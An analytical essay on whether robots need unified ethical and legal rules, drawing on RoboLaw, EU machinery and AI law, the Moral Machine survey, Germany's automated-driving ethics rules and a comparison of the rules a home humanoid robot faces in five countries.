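The practical case for a single framework like Asaro's is that separate rules can all work as intended and still fail together.

RoboLaw, a research project that the EU funded from 2012 to 2014, found that European law strictly controlled the safety and performance of surgical robots but not surgeons' ability to operate them, according to CORDIS's *Final Report Summary*. A hospital could therefore let someone with no training operate a fully compliant robot. The project proposed special training, a final exam and a European certificate for surgeons.

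Rules can also be in tension. The EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027, requires software-based safety systems to be able to record data about their decisions and keep it for a year. A care home may want its robot to delete video within a day. Both are possible if the robot logs events such as "person detected, arm stopped" without pictures, but the designers have to notice the problem before they decide what to store.

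None of this requires a single code. Carmakers, drivers and insurers, for example, follow different laws that work together fairly well. But somebody has to check how separate rules combine, and RoboLaw recommended further study of how the rules on product safety, hazardous substances and waste interact for each type of robot.

### Why RoboLaw gave up on a single code

The project examined whether existing law was adequate for robots or whether they needed a law of their own, a *lex robotica*. It concluded that robotics was too broad a field for either answer. Some robots might need new and detailed rules, but for many others it would probably be enough to adapt existing law sensibly.

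In Robohub's *RoboLaw* (2014), Andrea Bertolini, a lawyer on the project, pointed out that "robot" comes from science fiction and is not a technical term in engineering or law. The team saw no purpose in a definition that would cover artificial limbs, driverless cars and vacuum cleaners, so it gave up the idea of a uniform set of rules and studied driverless cars, robotic prostheses, surgical robots and care robots separately. Engineers first described how each technology worked, and the team then examined the ethical issues and the incentives that current law created.

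His best example is insurance. Driverless cars may have a great many owners, so a law requiring each owner to insure against injuring other people could work well and protect pedestrians. Prostheses have a small market at first, and the possible claims are large and hard to predict, so private insurers might refuse to cover them. The same requirement could then keep amputees from getting a useful limb.

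This is a strong argument against giving every robot the same detailed rules, but a weaker one against common principles. RoboLaw itself judged all four technologies by the rights in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. Although Bertolini opposed uniform rules for different kinds of robot, he thought the problems vary little from country to country, so lawmakers outside Europe could use the project's recommendations with some adaptation.

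In *Future Intelligent Autonomous Robots, Ethical by Design*, Dodig-Crnkovic, Holstein and Pelliccione (2021) examined how widely one list of requirements could apply. They began with a list for self-driving cars, including safety, privacy, transparency and accountability, and found that almost all of it applied to other robots. The main addition was the psychological effect of companion robots, including deception, which hardly arises with cars.

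Dodig-Crnkovic and colleagues then ranked the importance of each requirement for six classes of robot: transport, social, industrial, medical, military and entertainment. The three worked independently, and their rankings differed. Three people are a tiny sample, but if those who wrote the list disagree about its priorities, a government that adopts it will still have to make most of the difficult decisions. Some priorities do follow from what a robot does. The researchers thought privacy mattered less for an industrial robot than for a self-driving car, and most for a social robot that records people at close range.

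### Civilian and military robots

There are good reasons to hold military and civilian robots to a common standard. A bystander suffers the same injury whether the robot that runs her over belongs to an army or a supermarket. Parts and software also move easily between the two markets, as robot dogs fitted with rifles showed. If armies accept lower standards, a company could develop a robot for them and later sell much the same machine to a care home.

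The obvious objection to a single approach is that a weapon has to be able to hurt people. The laws of war allow soldiers to kill enemy fighters in some circumstances, but no product-safety law for care robots could allow killing. EU law therefore treats military and civilian robots separately. The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, does not apply to systems that are exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and the Machinery Regulation excludes machines built specially for military or police use. RoboLaw also excluded military robots, partly because of their "complex political implications", so its findings are little help here.

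But these exemptions go further than their purpose requires. A military robot that carries rations around a depot doesn't need permission to hurt anyone, and it could meet the same safety standard as a robot that carries linen around a hospital. Even an armed robot needs secure software, reliable sensors, records that investigators can read and a named person who is responsible for its use. States could require these for all robots and leave the question of lawful targets to the laws of war and the talks on autonomous weapons.

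Armies might reply that records can fall into enemy hands, which is a reason to encrypt them and limit who can read them.

### Moving to the laxest place

Shared rules between countries would save makers from redesigning a robot for each market and give people similar protection wherever they live. They would also make it harder for companies to escape strict rules by moving.

In December 2016 California revoked the registrations of Uber's self-driving test cars because the company would not apply for a state permit. Uber trucked the cars to Arizona, which required no such permit and whose governor publicly welcomed them. The Tempe crash followed fifteen months later. California's permit might not have prevented it, but the move shows how quickly a company can take its testing to a state with looser rules.

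CORDIS warns that if Europe discourages a type of robot, the robot will arrive anyway and will follow the standards and values of countries that moved faster, such as China or South Korea. This is a reason for Europe to make its own rules early, but CORDIS underestimates the influence of a large market. The EU can keep out products that break its rules, and a company that wants European customers may find it cheaper to build all its robots to European standards than to make two versions.

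De Pagter (2023), in *From EU Robotics and AI Governance to HRI Research*, describes how ethics was marginal in EU robotics policy before 2015 but became central within a few years. The Commission came to expect that trustworthiness would distinguish European technology from its rivals and strengthen the EU as a global regulator. That strategy influences finished products more than testing. Uber's experimental cars were not for sale in Arizona, so no buyer's rules applied to them.

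Different rules in different countries can also help lawmakers see what works. This is useful because, as RoboLaw accepted, lawmakers who act early do so with incomplete knowledge. If one country requires home robots to start with their cameras off and another doesn't, people can compare the complaints after two years. Japan has gone further by creating special zones, known as *Tokku*, that relax some ordinary rules so that researchers can test robots among the public.

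Countries can learn from such experiments only if someone collects and publishes the results. The people living under the laxer rule also haven't agreed to take part. Both points favour a shared minimum standard for serious physical dangers, above which countries can try different policies.

### Intercultural roboethics

Another objection to a universal robot ethics, from the philosopher Rafael Capurro, is that people in different cultures understand "ethics" itself differently. His "intercultural roboethics" takes this into account and examines robots in different cultural settings. *Living with Online Robots* (Capurro, 2015) quotes the Japanese researcher Naho Kitano on *rinri*, the Japanese word for ethics. In her account, *rinri* concerns the community and harmony in human relationships, while Western ethics starts more from the individual.

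The difference could affect the design of the medicine robot. A designer who starts from the individual will mostly ask whether the resident has made a free and informed choice. One who starts from *rinri* might also ask what the resident owes her family and carers, and whether a private talk with her daughter would be better than a formal report.

In *An Intercultural Dialogue on Roboethics* (Nakada and Capurro, 2013), Capurro argued that Western scholars treat their own disputes as universal. The debate about whether a robot is an autonomous moral agent, for example, assumes a mind separate from the world and from other people. He thought this assumption was foreign to Japan, where robots fit more easily into *ba*, a shared place in which people live and deal with each other. Japanese researchers who discuss roboethics might therefore be importing questions that matter little there.

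Neither philosopher offers survey evidence that ordinary Japanese people think this way. Capurro warns against arguing in clichés, and Kitano says that neither Japan nor the West is uniform. He also points out that Aristotle connected ethics with the household and the city, so Western ethics was never just about individuals. The discussion has mostly been between Japan and the West, with much less attention to African traditions such as *ubuntu*, in which people are understood through their relationships with others.

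Intercultural roboethics gives a company good reason to talk to residents and carers in Osaka before exporting a robot designed in Turin. It gives much less reason to vary the limit on how hard a robot's hand may squeeze, because a crushed finger is equally painful in both cities.

A national culture cannot settle what a particular resident wants, since many people disagree with their neighbours. The principles listed in Capurro (2011), *The Quest for Roboethics*, include individual autonomy and respect for cultural diversity. These conflict if local custom lets a son decide for his mother and she objects, because a robot that follows the custom would override her wishes.

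### The Moral Machine survey

The Moral Machine, an online survey about driverless cars, is the largest attempt to find out how far people in different countries agree. In *The Moral Machine experiment* (2018), Awad, Dsouza and colleagues report that the survey gathered 40 million decisions in ten languages from 233 countries and territories. About 2.3 million people had taken part, according to Quartz's *The East and West have very different ideas on who to save*.

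Participants typically answered 13 dilemmas in which a car could not avoid killing somebody, choosing whether it should stay on course or swerve. The researchers varied the number of possible victims and their age, sex, fitness and social status. They also varied whether the victims were people or pets, whether they were passengers or pedestrians, and whether pedestrians were crossing legally. They used the answers to estimate the strength of nine preferences. The three strongest were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old.

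MIT News reports that the team found no marked differences by age, education, gender, income, politics or religion among the 491,921 people who gave such details. Geography mattered more. Using the 130 countries with at least 100 responses, the team found three clusters:

- The Western cluster contains North America and many European countries.
- The Eastern cluster includes Japan and Taiwan, and also Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia, as Sophos' *Self-driving cars learn from us about who to sacrifice in a crash* (2018) notes.
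- The Southern cluster contains much of Latin America, together with France and some places with French influence.

*Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies* notes that even the three strongest preferences varied in strength by region. In the Eastern cluster, people cared more about sparing pedestrians who obeyed the law than about sparing the young. In the Southern cluster, the preference for sparing people of high social status was nearly as strong as the preference for sparing the young. Programming only the strongest preferences would therefore give different results in different regions, and in the Southern cluster it might come close to valuing executives above homeless people.

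The survey has other weaknesses as a guide to policy. Its participants were self-selected and disproportionately young, male and well educated. A hundred responses are very few for a whole country. *Trolleys, crashes, and perception* notes that the car in the dilemmas could identify everyone with complete certainty and predict exactly who would die, whereas a real car may be unable to tell whether the shape ahead is a child or a bin.

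The survey also required participants to favour one group over the other, so someone who thought age irrelevant could not say so in a dilemma between a child and a pensioner. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, added the option of treating both the same, and most people preferred it for features such as age and gender. This seriously weakens the survey as evidence of public support for sparing the young.

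The objection to settling moral questions by majority applies to the survey too. *Machine Ethics: Do Androids Dream of Being Good People?* argues that nobody would accept a school curriculum that taught children to copy the majority. It adds that engineers should work out how cars can avoid killing people, not whom to kill. *Ethical Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* tries to balance public preferences with moral theory, because human judgements contain bias and selfishness, but the public may not accept a policy that ignores its preferences.

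Awad and colleagues claimed less than some critics suggest. They offered the three strongest preferences as "building blocks for discussions" and accepted that policymakers might not endorse them. The survey is valuable when used this way, mainly because it helps a government predict where its policy will meet resistance.

### The German commission's rule

The German government's Ethics Commission had already set out 20 rules in *Automated and Connected Driving* (2017). Its members included lawyers, philosophers, engineers and a bishop. The rules agree with only part of what the survey's participants wanted.

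| Strongest preferences in the survey | The German commission's rules |
|---|---|
| Spare humans over animals | Agree: human life comes before animals and property |
| Spare more lives over fewer | Agree in part: general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable, but nobody may offset victims against one another |
| Spare the young over the old | Disagree: cars may not distinguish between people by age, sex, or physical or mental constitution |

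The commission based its rule on the equal dignity of every person, which no number of survey responses could override. Germany added the ban on weighing personal features to its law on autonomous driving in 2021.

The ban also has practical advantages. A car doesn't have to estimate anyone's age, and its decisions don't depend on features that it may misread. Countries could also share the ban more easily than a ranking of victims. If each country programmed cars with its own preferences, a car crossing the Rhine from Strasbourg to Kehl would pass from the Southern cluster to the Western one, and might have to switch to different rules about whom to spare. If both countries had cars ignore personal features, the car could behave the same way in each.

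The rule isn't neutral, though. People who think a child has more to lose than a 90-year-old man will see it as a mistake, and the survey suggests that many people in every cluster lean toward that view when they have to choose. The commission also left a hard question partly open, because reducing the number of injuries and offsetting victims against one another can look much the same in software.

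### Selling a humanoid for the home

Rules for actual robots rarely mention such dilemmas. Suppose a company wants to sell a humanoid robot that tidies a home, carries things and reminds people to take their pills. It runs on a battery, learns from experience and takes spoken instructions through a language model. The company makes no medical claims for the robot, because they could subject it to much stricter medical device law. In December 2026, the company faces roughly the following rules.

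| Place | Before sale | Voluntary, or still to come |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Assess the risks, compile a technical file, meet machinery or appliance rules and radio rules, and attach the CE mark. Make sure people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious | Outside checks on safety functions that rely on machine learning, from 20 January 2027. Duties for high-risk AI in products, where they apply, from 2 August 2028 |
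| China | Meet general rules on product quality, radio equipment and personal data, and possibly rules on humanlike AI | Guidance on humanoids |
| South Korea | Obtain the electrical and radio certificates that apply. Tell users in advance that the robot uses generative AI | The robot ethics charter |
| Japan | Meet electrical and radio rules | Certification under the ISO standard for personal care robots, and government guidance on AI |
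| United States | Obtain authorisation for the radio equipment and meet any consumer-product rules that apply | Industry safety standards for robots |

The EU requires the most of robot makers, but many of its rules don't apply yet. The 2006 Machinery Directive remains in force until January and usually lets a maker certify this kind of robot itself. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law delayed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. A company that sells its humanoid this winter therefore avoids some checks that a competitor will face next year.

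The Machinery Regulation will also cover matters that older machinery law hardly considered. Makers will have to take account of the psychological stress that working with a machine can cause. Where relevant, a robot with self-evolving behaviour must respond to people appropriately and tell them what it will do and why. This comes close to roboethics, though lawmakers wrote it as a safety requirement.

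China's industry ministry issued national guidance on humanoids in 2023 that is mostly a plan for building an industry. It set targets for mass production and a reliable supply chain, and treated safety and ethics as secondary. Industry bodies in Shanghai published voluntary governance guidelines in 2024 that call on makers to protect human dignity and prepare for emergencies. The South China Morning Post reported in July 2026 that new binding rules on humanlike AI services were about to take effect, and they might well cover a humanoid that offers its owner companionship.

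In 2008, South Korea passed a law to promote intelligent robots. It lets the government issue an ethics charter, but companies can sell robots without following the charter. The country's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, binds companies, but its heavier duties apply to "high-impact" uses such as certain medical and public services, so they may not cover a robot that mostly tidies up. Japan's 2025 AI law promotes research and relies on guidance and cooperation, without penalties for companies that ignore it.

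The United States has no general federal approval process for home robots. A company must report dangerous defects to the Consumer Product Safety Commission once it learns of them, and it can expect lawsuits if a robot hurts someone, so control comes largely after the sale.

The five systems overlap most on batteries, electrical faults and radio signals, where engineers can measure the danger. None of them covers what the company's robot should do when someone refuses a pill. A humanoid could pass every check in the table whether it reported every refusal to the resident's daughter or none of them.

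### Which kinds of consistency can go together

Consistent verdicts and rules that fit together support each other. A maker can hardly design a robot to treat like cases alike if privacy law, the care home's policy and the company's own instructions conflict about when to call a nurse. Both kinds of consistency are compatible with RoboLaw's objection, because a surgical robot and a care robot can have different sets of rules that are each coherent.

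Countries could adopt shared minimum rules on physical safety, security, record-keeping and human responsibility without much conflict. These rules depend little on culture, and most could apply to military robots too. Each country could still set stricter rules. Common rules would have made Uber's move to Arizona less attractive.

Conflict arises when people want shared rules to also settle moral priorities. One worldwide ranking of victims, or one rule on how far a daughter may speak for her mother, would make robots consistent across borders but override the views of many people who live with them. Local rules would override fewer people's views but lead robots to treat similar cases differently. A robot can still be consistent within one home, as long as residents know its settings and have some say in them.

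Some rules are too important to leave to local custom. The German ban on choosing victims by personal features and a competent adult's right to refuse medicine both protect individuals from the majority, so there is a strong case for adopting them widely. How a robot words a reminder to take medicine, and how many times it asks, can safely vary.

Policy experiments conflict with uniform rules, but less so if governments agree on what to measure. For example, if Japan and Italy tried different default settings for robot cameras and counted complaints the same way, their policies would be inconsistent for a few years, but they would then have a better basis for agreeing.

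A single standard for civilian and military robots is the hardest to combine with the rest. Armies will reject it if it forbids harm, but if it allows as much harm as armies need, it will be useless in a care home.
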